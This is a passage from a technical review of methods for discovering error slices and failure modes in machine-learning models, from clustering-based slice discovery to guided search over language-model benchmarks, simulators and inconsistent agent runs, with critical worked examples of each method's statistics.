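The method adjusts the groups until they make the whole dataset as likely as possible. With γ = 0, it clusters by position alone. A larger γ favours groups whose items share one kind of outcome, such as collapsed lungs that the classifier called healthy, even if the X-rays look less alike. Domino then describes each group with the phrase closest to its average position, after subtracting the average for the group's main category.

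d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, don't divide up the whole dataset. They search the model's own final layer for one region with a high average loss. Each item gets the weight

weight = max(1 − τ × squared distance from the region's centre, 0)

where τ controls the region's size. The method moves the centre and changes τ to maximise the weighted average loss. The user sets a minimum for the total weight, since otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst item. After finding one region, the method lowers the losses inside it and searches again, much like the reset in the 2023 algorithm.

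On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained only on English consistently classified as negative. The second contained long-winded reviews of novels. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabeled, such as an angry review rated four or five stars. Searching for a region instead of the individual reviews with the highest losses therefore gave some protection against wrong labels.

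The results on 6,000 chest X-rays were less clear. Two groups had an obvious common feature, a letter R at the side of the image in one and very high contrast in the other, but both were also easy to spot among the X-rays with the highest losses. D'Eon and colleagues lacked the radiology expertise to judge whether the other groups had anything in common.

### How often the groups match a planted slice

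Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice. They created the weaknesses in three ways. Some slices were rare, making up 1 to 10% of their category. Others, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains, went against a correlation that the model could rely on. In the rest, 1 to 30% of the labels were wrong.

With every true label available, Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. The 36% may understate Domino's performance, because a trained model can have other weak slices that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice were scattered at random. On natural images in these simulations, of the ten items that best fitted the group closest to the planted slice, an average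 of 5.7 belonged to that slice.

For trained models on natural images, embeddings from large pretrained networks beat those from the tested classifier by nearly 15 percentage points on the same ten-item measure. This matters for the 2023 experiments, which relied on the classifier's own embedding. The gap was much smaller for slices that went against a correlation. For example, a classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its embedding is likely to separate X-rays with and without one.

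For these correlation slices, grouping items only by true label and prediction did better than Domino on natural images. In the hospital's case, this would put all the missed collapses in one group. If most of them lack a drain, a radiologist would notice without any clustering.

### What people conclude from a slice

A planted slice comes with a name, but a real user has to work out what a group of images has in common by looking at them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people reach the right conclusion. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from another clustering method called PlaneSpot, and four random samples of the model's errors, for a total of 60 slices.

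Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 images. For each slice, they described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly and marked the images that fitted the description. Three students saw each slice, and the 15 students produced 180 hypotheses in total. Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

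| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino led to significantly more correct hypotheses than random errors did, and no other difference in correctness was statistically significant. On matching images, both clustering methods did significantly better than random errors. Clustering can help, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses from the better method were wrong, and a third of those from random errors were correct.

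More troublingly, hypotheses that fitted more of a slice's images were not noticeably more likely to be correct. You would expect them to be if the slices were meaningful patterns. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two clustering methods.

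Suppose, for example, that the model misses the giraffe in 20% of all giraffe photographs and also in 20% of the 300 that show a fence, so fences make no difference. Photographs with fences lie close together, and a method that looks for errors may return 20 of them, including 16 in which the model missed the giraffe. All 20 fit the description "giraffe behind a fence", and the model fails on 80% of them. A user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model does worse when there is a fence, because the method left out most of the fence photographs that the model got right. Johnson and colleagues suspect that existing methods mislead users in this way because they are designed to favour images with errors.

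Nguyen and Nguyen's patterns carry a similar risk, since their definition sets no minimum error rate.

The three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two clustering methods, and three different descriptions for 30%. This disagreement somewhat supports Nguyen and Nguyen's objection that human recognition is a subjective test, but it doesn't show that their own rule finds groups with a shared cause.

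### Measuring coherence and naming attributes first

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a measure of coherence that needs neither people nor planted slices. It connects each item to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding, then calculates

compactness = number of connections between members of the slice / number of members

Compactness is the average number of a slice member's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If a slice contains 50 X-rays and each has six of its ten nearest neighbours in the slice, the compactness is 6. Larger slices tend to score higher, so comparisons are fair only between slices of the same size.

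The paper's method, MCSD, looks for the slice with the highest combination of loss and compactness, up to a size the user chooses. On Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, it matched the planted slices better than three earlier methods. The table shows, for each method, the share of its ten highest-ranked items that belonged to the planted slice.

| Method | Slices against a correlation | Rare slices | Slices with wrong labels |
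|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

These results also bear on a dispute between the two 2022 papers. d'Eon and colleagues suspected that the Domino experiments had run Spotlight with poor settings. In this later test by a different team, Domino again outperformed Spotlight, though only slightly on slices that went against a correlation.

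MCSD's high compactness scores are weak evidence for the method, because compactness is part of what it maximises. The planted slices provide a more independent test of the measure. Compactness ranked the four methods in the same order as the planted slices did for rare and mislabelled slices, but for the others it put Spotlight ahead of Domino. Compactness therefore seems to capture something people would name. It can't rule out the giraffe problem, though, since the 20 fence photographs could be very compact and also have a high loss.

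Another approach names the attributes first and then uses them to form slices. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue in *HiBug2* that clustering often produces incoherent slices because embeddings mix many attributes that don't matter for the task. Their program prompts a multimodal language model for attributes that might cause errors, such as lighting or a hidden object, and tags every image with them. It then calculates the model's accuracy for each combination of tags shared by at least ten images. In the giraffe example, the accuracy for all 300 fence photographs would not be unusual.

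*LADDER* (2024) points out that such a program misses some patterns of error when attributes on its list are missing or insufficient. Small slices can also look bad by chance. If a model is 80% accurate everywhere, about 3% of slices with ten images will have an accuracy of 50% or less. A program that checks 1,000 such slices would report about 33 weaknesses that don't exist.

The photographs already had true labels, but nobody had recorded which ones showed, for example, a giraffe behind a fence, so Johnson and colleagues had to check by hand which photographs fit each hypothesis. They ranked the photographs by similarity to its description and looked through the ranking to find up to 40 matches.

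### Asking the annotator about membership

Zhang and colleagues spend the annotation budget on judgements of slice membership. Their method, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, starts with a few items whose slice membership is known and a larger set with only true labels. In each round, the method picks an item and the annotator judges whether it belongs to the slice. These answers are used to train a second classifier to predict membership for all the other items, while the model under test stays fixed.

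The experiments used online comments labelled for toxicity, and slices called "female", "christian", "likes", "disagree" and "sad". A column in the dataset replaced the annotator. Zhang and colleagues represented each comment in two ways, as an embedding from the second-to-last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and as features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features individually. The researchers tried two membership classifiers, a small neural network and a linear classifier, which separates members from non-members with a flat boundary.

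One study compared seven methods of choosing the next comment to label for the "disagree" slice. Three favoured comments whose membership in the slice was uncertain, three favoured variety, and one picked at random. The three uncertainty-based methods reached higher accuracy with fewer labels in both representations.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three uncertainty rules should make the same choices for a yes-or-no question. The first picks the comment whose likelier answer has the lowest probability, the second picks the one whose two answers have the closest probabilities, and the third picks the one with the highest entropy. If the two probabilities add up to one, all three rules pick the comment whose probability of membership is closest to 0.5. The three results are then repeated runs of one rule, and any differences between them are due to chance.

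The table shows the best accuracy that each combination reached on "disagree".

| Representation | Membership classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Embedding | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The first row is the basis for the claim that the method can save up to 98% of the labels. But each figure is the highest value a combination reached on the test data, and the highest of many fluctuating values tends to be inflated by luck. Zhang and colleagues also say that the neural network required careful tuning. A hospital would need extra labelled items for that tuning, so it would need more than 250 labels in total. The linear classifier with sparse-autoencoder features needed little or no tuning, so its 83.0% from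 1,000 labels is the more realistic guide.

### What 85.8% accuracy means

Accuracy is hard to interpret without the slice's base rate, the share of comments that belong to it. If only 10% belong, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The paper doesn't report the base rate for "disagree", so the table shows what the results would mean at several possible values.

| Share of comments in the slice | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Share of its mistakes avoided at 85.8% | Share avoided at 83.0% |
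|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 72% | 66% |
| 30% | 70% | 53% | 43% |
| 20% | 80% | 29% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | none | none |

The results would be good if half the comments belonged to the slice and worthless if a tenth did. The slice may have been small. According to Zhang and colleagues, the linear classifier did not improve significantly on "disagree" with fewer than 1,000 labels, yet its best accuracy was just over 80%. A classifier that mostly gave the more common answer would behave like this if about 20% of the comments belonged to the slice. But so would one that learned most of what it could from its first few labels, so the size of the slice remains uncertain.

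Even with a known base rate, accuracy doesn't distinguish missed members from wrongly included comments, a difference that matters to the user. If 20% of the 12,504 comments belong to the slice, there are about 2,500 members, and a classifier with 85.8% accuracy makes about 1,780 mistakes. It might miss 1,780 members and include no comments that don't belong, or it might find every member and include 1,780 comments that don't belong. Reporting recall (the share of members it finds) and precision (the share of selected comments that are members) would distinguish these cases.

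### Whether the slices contain more errors

The slices in these experiments may not be error slices. Their names match columns in a public collection of about two million comments from Civil Comments, a platform that shut down in 2017, according to Perspective API. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists "disagree", "likes" and "sad" as metadata about the comment, along with its creation date. Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* defines "sad" as the number of such reactions from users. "Disagree" is presumably the number of readers who clicked a button to disagree.

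None of these columns records a model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a toxicity classifier errs on any of the slices, so readers can't tell whether it does worse on comments that people disagreed with than on the rest. The identity slices are closer to the paper's motivation, since a toxicity classifier might do badly on comments that mention women or Christians. These slices were also easier, and the linear classifier learned them well from a few hundred labels.

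Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wording. Comments about women often contain the same few words, while readers can disagree with almost anything. The number of "disagree" clicks also depends on who read a comment, which its text doesn't reveal, so a human annotator couldn't reliably tell whether a comment belongs to the "disagree" slice either. Membership in this slice is therefore a poor substitute for the question in Zhang and colleagues' introduction, whether two wrong answers come from the same kind of mistake. Real answers to that question might be inconsistent too, since Johnson and colleagues' students often disagreed about what a group of errors had in common.

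The experiments also start from a slice that someone has already defined, so the method learns which examples belong to the slice but doesn't discover it. The method is still useful after the 2023 algorithm, which moves on from a pattern once it has found about ten members. If those members suggest that the classifier fails on X-rays without drains, the radiologist could check a few hundred X-rays for a visible drain, and a membership classifier could sort the rest of the archive. The radiologist would have to check some X-rays that the original classifier got right. Otherwise, the hospital couldn't calculate the error rate for X-rays without drains, which Johnson and colleagues' test requires.

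An imperfect membership classifier would distort that error rate. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong on 60% of the X-rays without drains and 10% of the others. If a third of the X-rays that the membership classifier selects as having no drain actually have one, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the measured error rate will be 43%. This is still high enough to reveal the pattern, but a weaker pattern might be missed.

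### Learning a boundary and locating a cluster

Selecting by uncertainty worked well for Zhang and colleagues, but the active-learning methods in the 2023 experiments did worse than random sampling on average. The search has to learn different things in the two tasks.

If all 12,504 comments stood in a line, with members of the slice at one end and everyone else at the other, only the position of the boundary would be unknown. The most uncertain comment would be the one in the middle, and the annotator's answer would rule out half of the possible positions. Repeating this would find the exact boundary within 14 queries. With 14 random labels, the best guess would typically put more than 400 comments on the wrong side.

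Suppose instead that the slice consists of 40 comments next to each other somewhere in the line. If the middle comment isn't a member, we learn almost nothing about where the members are. Labelling every fortieth comment would work better, finding the first member after about 157 queries on average. A binary search on each side would then locate both ends of the group in at most 12 more. Nearly all the queries go toward finding the group, and choosing queries by uncertainty helps only with the last few.

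The problem would be worse if there were a second group. A membership classifier trained on the first group would confidently predict "no" for comments far from it, so an uncertainty rule would keep querying near the first group's edge. The second group would remain an unknown unknown, like the white dogs that a classifier confidently labels as cats.

The two sets of experiments also used uncertainty from different models. In 2023, BADGE used the tested classifier's uncertainty about its own predictions, which stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues used the uncertainty of the membership classifier, which they could retrain after every batch of answers. This retraining doesn't alter the model under test, so it can't make a slice disappear halfway through the search.

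The reversal applies only to uncertainty. Coreset, which spreads its queries as widely as possible, did badly in 2023, and a lightweight version of it was among the variety-based rules that fell behind on "disagree". Spreading queries should help when the groups are still unknown, as it does in the line of comments, but in 2023 it didn't help enough without a way to follow up on the errors it found.

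## Using other models' results to guide the search, 2025 to 2026

Nguyen and Nguyen's algorithm starts with the same value for every item, so its first queries are little better than guesses. But a hospital that replaces its X-ray classifier may have records of the images that earlier classifiers got wrong, and the new one may well err on similar images. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use this kind of evidence from the first query.

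*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, does this for language models. Its pool is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. A query means running the new model on one question and scoring the result as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The cost comes from running the model and, for some tasks, having people or another model judge its output. The hospital has a harder problem because it can't tell where earlier classifiers erred without true labels. It could therefore learn from its archive of diagnosed X-rays but not from its unlabelled pool.

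### Questions that models fail together

The method describes the new model's scores with a Gaussian process, as the 2023 algorithm does, but it takes the starting assumptions, called the prior, from N past models:

mean(x) = average score of the past models on question x

covariance(x, z) = sum over past models of [score on x − mean(x)] × [score on z − mean(z)] / (N − 1)

The covariance is positive if the same models tend to fail on both questions, and negative if the models that fail on one tend to get the other right. The wording of the questions plays no part. Once the new model has scored y on question A, the prediction for x becomes

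new mean(x) = mean(x) + covariance(x, A) / [variance(A) + σ²] × [y − mean(A)]

where σ² is the noise variance. Suppose there are five past models, σ² is 0.1 and the new model fails on A.

| Question | Past models that failed | Predicted score before | Predicted score after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.075 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| C | 4, 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
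| D | 1, 2, 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.294 |
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.075 |
| F | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction for B rises from 0.4 to 0.6 because both models that failed on B also failed on A. The prediction for C falls because the new model now looks less like models 4 and 5.

Huang and colleagues define the failure region as the set of inputs whose score is at least some threshold λ. The search doesn't know the scores in advance, so it considers every question for which

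mean + β × √variance ≥ λ

With β = 0, these are the questions with at least a 50% chance of being in the region, and a negative β raises that threshold. The search queries the one with the highest variance. If λ is 0.5, B, D and E qualify, and the search picks D, although E is much more likely to be an error. Querying E would add little information, because the past models had exactly the same results on E as on A.

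This rule suits someone who wants to find many different errors. Unlike Nguyen and Nguyen's weighted sum, it ranks near-duplicates such as E last, so a failure pattern is harder to confirm.

The method can also use text embeddings, and it has to when nobody has tested past models on the same questions. It then treats questions with similar text as having related scores. In one version, a small network adjusts the embeddings to fit the past models' scores as well as possible.

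### Results on existing questions

Huang and colleagues searched two pools of questions for errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, using 100 queries per run. The pools were 1,603 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require combining several facts, and 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K.

| Selection | StrategyQA: errors | StrategyQA: queries to first error | GSM8K: errors | GSM8K: queries to first error |
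|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 48% | 3 | 30% | 4 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 46% | 4 | 28% | 4 |
| Random | 17% | 9.3 | 7% | 11.7 |

The search found nearly three times as many errors as random selection on StrategyQA and more than four times as many on GSM8K. Both guided versions used text embeddings, so the experiment doesn't test whether the covariance between past models' scores helps find errors. Adjusting the embeddings to past scores didn't help.

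Random selection was also the only baseline on existing questions. An obvious alternative is to use the past results directly and query the questions in order of how many past models failed them, which needs no Gaussian process. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the more elaborate method adds.

The number of runs is also uncertain. The paper reports ten, but all the average error rates and waiting times in this experiment end in .0, .3 or .7 before rounding to whole numbers, as averages over three runs would. This hardly matters for the comparison between guided and random selection, where the gap is large, but the gap between the two embeddings could easily be chance.

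Huang and colleagues measure variety by combining how evenly the items are spread over topics with how far apart they lie in an embedding. The highest possible score under their formula is 0.75. Guided selection scored between 0.51 and 0.58, and random selection scored 0.59 on both pools. The guided items covered about as many topics but were more alike in content, which might mean that some belonged to failure patterns. But the measure uses 100 items, and random selection would have found only about 70 errors on GSM8K even in ten runs. The measure therefore seems to include questions that the model answered correctly, which makes it a poor guide to the variety of the errors.

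A search that favours questions most other models "failed" will tend to collect questions with wrong official answers as well as hard questions. The new model's apparent errors on the faulty questions will then seem to confirm the prediction that it would fail them. Someone should therefore check the official answers to the questions the search finds before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Results that depend on writing new questions

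A second set of experiments used a few likely errors from the search to prompt another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, for a harder question of the same kind. One version also assigned a topic to avoid repetition, chosen by an upper-confidence-bound rule like the 2017 bandit's. The table shows the share of new questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to get wrong. The guided rows use the original embeddings.

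| How the generator was guided | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| Likely errors as examples | 40% | 28% |
| Likely errors and an assigned topic | 26% | 31% |
| Random questions as examples | 22% | 6% |
| Random topic only | 20% | 5% |
| No guidance | 30% | 7% |

Choosing the examples well seems to matter, since using likely errors as examples led to far more failures than using random questions. For the maths problems, though, the prompts also differed, because only the guided versions included an instruction to mimic the reasoning in the examples. In the StrategyQA style, assigning a topic did worse than giving no guidance. The benefit of assigning topics was greater variety, with a score of 0.74 against 0.64.

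These rates also depend on whether the generator's answers are right. In a sample of 80 generated questions, Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. In five of the eight it got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the experiment missed those errors. They conclude that the reported rates are a lower bound, but they base this on only eight cases.

At least three of the five published maths "failures" from the guided search have no proper answer. In one, a player answers 15 trivia questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 11.25 right answers. Another omits the size of four square panels, which is needed to work out how much of a rug they leave uncovered. The third contains two contradictory statements about a man's age. A request for harder questions may produce impossible ones, and a search would then learn to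 produce more of them. The results on existing questions are therefore better evidence about the search method.

### When the new model fails in new ways

No past model failed on question F, so its mean and variance are both zero. Results on other questions cannot change that prediction, so the search will never query F. If the new model fails on a hundred such questions, a search that relies on past scores alone will miss all of them.

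The limitation extends beyond this extreme case. When past scores are the only source, the prediction for a new model is always the past average plus a mixture of the ways past models differed from that average, so it can't include a weakness that no earlier model had. Text embeddings are less rigid because they leave some uncertainty about every question, but a low prior probability of failure in a region will still delay the search there.

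In the experiments, a bad prior could make estimates of a model's error rate much less accurate. With 13 queries on GSM8K, the estimate based on past scores was off by 1.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. For Gemma 3 12B, a small model whose errors were unlike the others', the estimate was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. When each prior was built from only two past models, the worst pairs led to estimation errors up to 100 times as large as the best pairs did.

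Huang and colleagues therefore cluster models that gave similar answers on other benchmarks, and use only the past models in the new model's cluster. If fewer than three remain, the method gives no estimate.

| Choice of past models | Estimates given, out of 78 | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 78 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Same cluster | 78 | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
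| Same cluster, abstaining below three | 61 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |

Judging from the averages, the estimates in the 17 rejected cases would have been off by about 8 points, so the abstentions were well placed. But using every past model gave nearly the same average error without any abstentions, so the clustering itself seems to have helped little.

The safeguard also requires the new model's results on other benchmarks. For a model with no results, the experiments used all the past models without selection, and an unnoticed difference is most likely in this case. The rule applies to estimates, so a search that abstained would still need another way to choose its queries, such as the 2023 algorithm.

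*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models from those of older ones, and found that a small initial evaluation of the new model helped more than adding more old models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes that new models can differ as a group from old ones. Both papers concern scores on whole benchmarks, but the same caution about relying on old models applies to single questions. A search could choose its first 20 queries at random and drop the prior if errors turn up where the prior predicted none.

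### Why the search's error rate is not the model's

Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 48% of the StrategyQA questions that the search picked and on 17% of those picked at random. Only the 17% estimates the model's error rate, because a better search would have raised the 48% without any change in the model.

Huang and colleagues treat finding errors and estimating their rate as two objectives that share one Gaussian process. For the rate, they average the current predictions over all M questions in the pool:

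estimated error rate = [mean(x₁) + mean(x₂) + … + mean(x_M)] / M

In the small example, the only query found an error, so the error rate among queried items is 100%. The predictions for all six questions average 0.53, up from 0.43 before the query.

The two objectives also lead to different queries. For the estimate, the method picks the question that most reduces the variance of this average. At the start of the example, it would pick B, whose score is most closely tied to the total. The failure search would skip B because its predicted score of 0.4 is below the threshold. The variance doesn't depend on the answers, so a user can choose all the estimation queries in advance and run them at the same time.

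On StrategyQA, 16 queries gave an estimate off by 1.1 points, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. Huang and colleagues prove that such estimates are unbiased if the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the past models'. They also prove a bound on the error, but it is informative only when there are far more past models than test questions. Their experiments used at most 15 past models and hundreds of questions per benchmark, so the evidence for accuracy comes only from the experiments.

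If there is any doubt about the prior, a separate random sample is safer. The hospital could set aside 100 of its 600 labels. With a true error rate of 10%, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, however unusual the classifier. Using the weighting of Kossen and colleagues, the hospital could favour likely errors when choosing those 100 cases and still correct the estimate for that preference.

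*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, by Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, uses a single search to look for failures in self-driving vehicles and estimate how often they occur.

### Testing with a cheaper counterpart

Past models can only supply results for inputs that somebody has already tested. For robots and vehicles, a simulator can supply a result for any scenario on demand. Parashar and colleagues pair the system they want to test, the target, with a simulated proxy that takes fewer resources to run. The proxy and the target may fail in different scenarios, so the method uses the proxy's scores only as far as they agree with what is known about the target.

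To judge a scenario, it first predicts the target's scores on n similar scenarios, using a model trained on the target tests so far. It then runs the proxy on these and on k further ones:

risk = average predicted target score on the n scenarios + β × (average proxy score on the k scenarios − average proxy score on the n scenarios)

β = k/(n + k) × covariance(target, proxy) / variance(proxy)

Suppose the predicted target scores for ten scenarios average 0.30 and the proxy's scores on the same ten average 0.40. The proxy averages 0.60 on 90 other scenarios, which suggests that the first ten were unusually easy. If the covariance divided by the variance is 0.5, β is 0.45, and the estimated risk rises to 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.39. If the proxy's scores are unrelated to the target's, β is zero and the estimate stays at 0.30.

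The proxy reduces the variance of the estimate, but it can't correct a bias in the predictions for the target. The reduction depends on the correlation between the two systems. It can be up to 25% at a correlation of 0.5, but only about 2% at 0.15.

A search that followed only these risk estimates would tend to stay near its first failures. To prevent this, Parashar and colleagues apply a coverage test before estimating risk. The test groups previously tested scenarios into clusters and calculates how likely each candidate is to belong to one of them or to start a new one. Candidates far from every cluster, or between two of them, score highest, so an early failure doesn't by itself give nearby scenarios an advantage at this stage.

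An experiment with KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, shows what each part contributes. The target system detected vehicles in these scenes, and the proxy results came from synthetic copies of the scenes. Coverage here is the average distance between the failures found.

| Version of the search | Tests that found a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24% | 0.78 |
| Without the proxy | 14% | 0.79 |
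| Without the coverage test | 30% | 0.60 |
| Coverage test only | 11% | 0.91 |

The version without the proxy made additional predictions for the target instead, so the improvement from 14% to 24% came from the proxy's results themselves. With the coverage test, the search found fewer failures, but they were more widely spread, which is the trade-off the test is designed to make.

On nuPlan, a collection of driving scenarios, the proxy replayed recorded traffic, while the target test let the scene respond to the car. With 170 tests, 32% of the scenarios chosen by the search with the proxy were failures, compared with 35% without the proxy and at most 23% for random testing. The correlation between the two systems was only about 0.15 in the regions with failures. The proxy's only apparent benefit was slightly wider coverage, mainly of the most severe failures. These results suggest checking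 how well the two systems agree before running the proxy thousands of times.

A third experiment tested whether a real four-legged robot moved at the commanded speed. With 30 tests, 60% of the scenarios from the paired search were failures, compared with 50% for the method of Sinha and colleagues. At the highest severity, the figures were 20% and 0%. There were only two runs, so these differences are uncertain. The failures shared a cause, but it lay partly in the test area. At high speeds the robot reached the cardboard boxes around the edge, and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Someone who saw only the failed speeds might conclude that the robot can't walk fast.

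Average distance is also a questionable measure for a search that aims to find patterns. Twenty scattered failures can score higher than two groups of ten similar ones, even though only the groups would count as patterns under Nguyen and Nguyen's definition.

### Forced exploration when failures lie apart

A search can also draw on general knowledge instead of test results. The language model in *AutoODD* does this when it proposes the next test by reasoning about earlier failures. One experiment used ten digits in ten colours. The researchers trained one classifier without any sevens, another without any cyan digits, and a third without ten random digit-colour combinations. The language model found the failures much faster when they shared a digit or a colour than when they were random combinations, which had no common feature to reason from.

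The experiment also compared a search in which the Gaussian process overrode 10% of the choices with one that had no overrides. The search without overrides finished sooner but was not guaranteed to reach every part of the pool. The large advantage of overrides in finding failures came from a second experiment, which used 1,440 combinations of weather, background and other conditions for an aircraft-detection system. The paper attributes this advantage partly to failures that lay far apart.

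The paper describes the overrides inconsistently, so it is unclear what they did. In its algorithm, they pick the input most likely to fail, which is exploitation, but the discussion of the results mentions picking the most uncertain input, which is exploration. The experiment therefore can't show whether forced exploration found the separate failures.

Even if the overrides do explore, a guarantee of eventual coverage is of little use on a small budget. If the language model kept choosing combinations it had already tested, and every override picked a new one, covering all 1,440 combinations would take about 14,400 steps.

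## Searching for failures that occur only on some runs, 2026

A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same X-ray, so one correct label is enough to tell whether it gets that X-ray wrong. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next, so a single success is weak evidence that it will succeed again. The search therefore has to divide its budget of trials (single runs of a task) between untried tasks and repeats of earlier ones.

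### How often the outcome changes

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on each of 50 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of them at least once in five runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that overall success rates varied from run to run even without deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, with a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points.

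An agent that fails a task on 20% of runs will pass five runs in a row 33% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 14 runs per task, or 980 runs for 70 such tasks.

The number of tasks that look inconsistent also depends on how often someone runs them. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the chance that r runs of a task with success rate q will show both outcomes:

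1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If a model succeeds at a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 27% in three runs and 65% in ten. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites mixed outcomes for 22.5% of the model and task pairs on one benchmark, so this figure probably underestimates how many pairs can both succeed and fail.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied how to choose which prompts to test again after a model has passed them. They tested a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 5,694 prompts designed to check for unsafe answers. 4,923 prompts produced no failures in the first five runs, but 790 of these failed at least once in a separate set of 150 runs. A program trained on the first five runs ranked the 4,923 prompts by risk, and the top 10% contained 25% of the 790 that later failed. Ranking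 prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well, with 24%.

Repeated runs also give the judging program more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will flag about 14% of prompts that always get safe answers at least once in 150 runs. Broadwater and Broadwater's judging program agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers, so some of the 790 may be false alarms.

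### What a search can predict

A search can find which tasks fail often, but it can do little to predict which run of a task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored about 80,000 runs of a coding agent using only the failure rate of each combination of task and model. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the higher score 94.5% of the time. Two runs of the same task by the same model always get the same score, so the score can't show which is more likely to fail. Programs that used the first few steps of a run did little better than chance on such pairs.

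In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that differences between tasks accounted for 30 to 77% of the variation in agents' scores on one benchmark, depending on the model. The rest came from the agents' own inconsistency.

### Thompson sampling

A search guided by observed failure rates needs to treat a rate based on three trials differently from one based on 300. Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, does this by keeping a probability distribution for each task's failure rate instead of a single estimate.

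The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. An untried task starts at Beta(1, 1), where every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each failure adds one to the first parameter and each pass adds one to the second. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both.

Suppose task A has failed in two of three trials, and nobody has tried task B. A's failure rate then has the distribution Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6, while B's has Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. A greedy search would run A again. Thompson sampling draws one failure rate from each distribution and runs the task with the higher draw. If A's draw is x, B's draw exceeds it with probability 1 − x. This averages 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the search runs B 40% of the time. The next table shows how B's results change this percentage.

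| Results for B so far | Distribution for B | Chance that the search picks B over A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 40% |
| One pass | Beta(1, 2) | 20% |
| Two passes | Beta(1, 3) | 11% |
| One failure | Beta(2, 1) | 60% |

One passing run makes B less attractive but doesn't rule it out, which suits failures that occur only on some runs. Exploration also decreases without a preset schedule, because the distributions narrow as results accumulate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with a search that picks options at random in a fixed share of its trials. Those random picks keep testing options that are almost certainly poor as often as ones the search knows little about.

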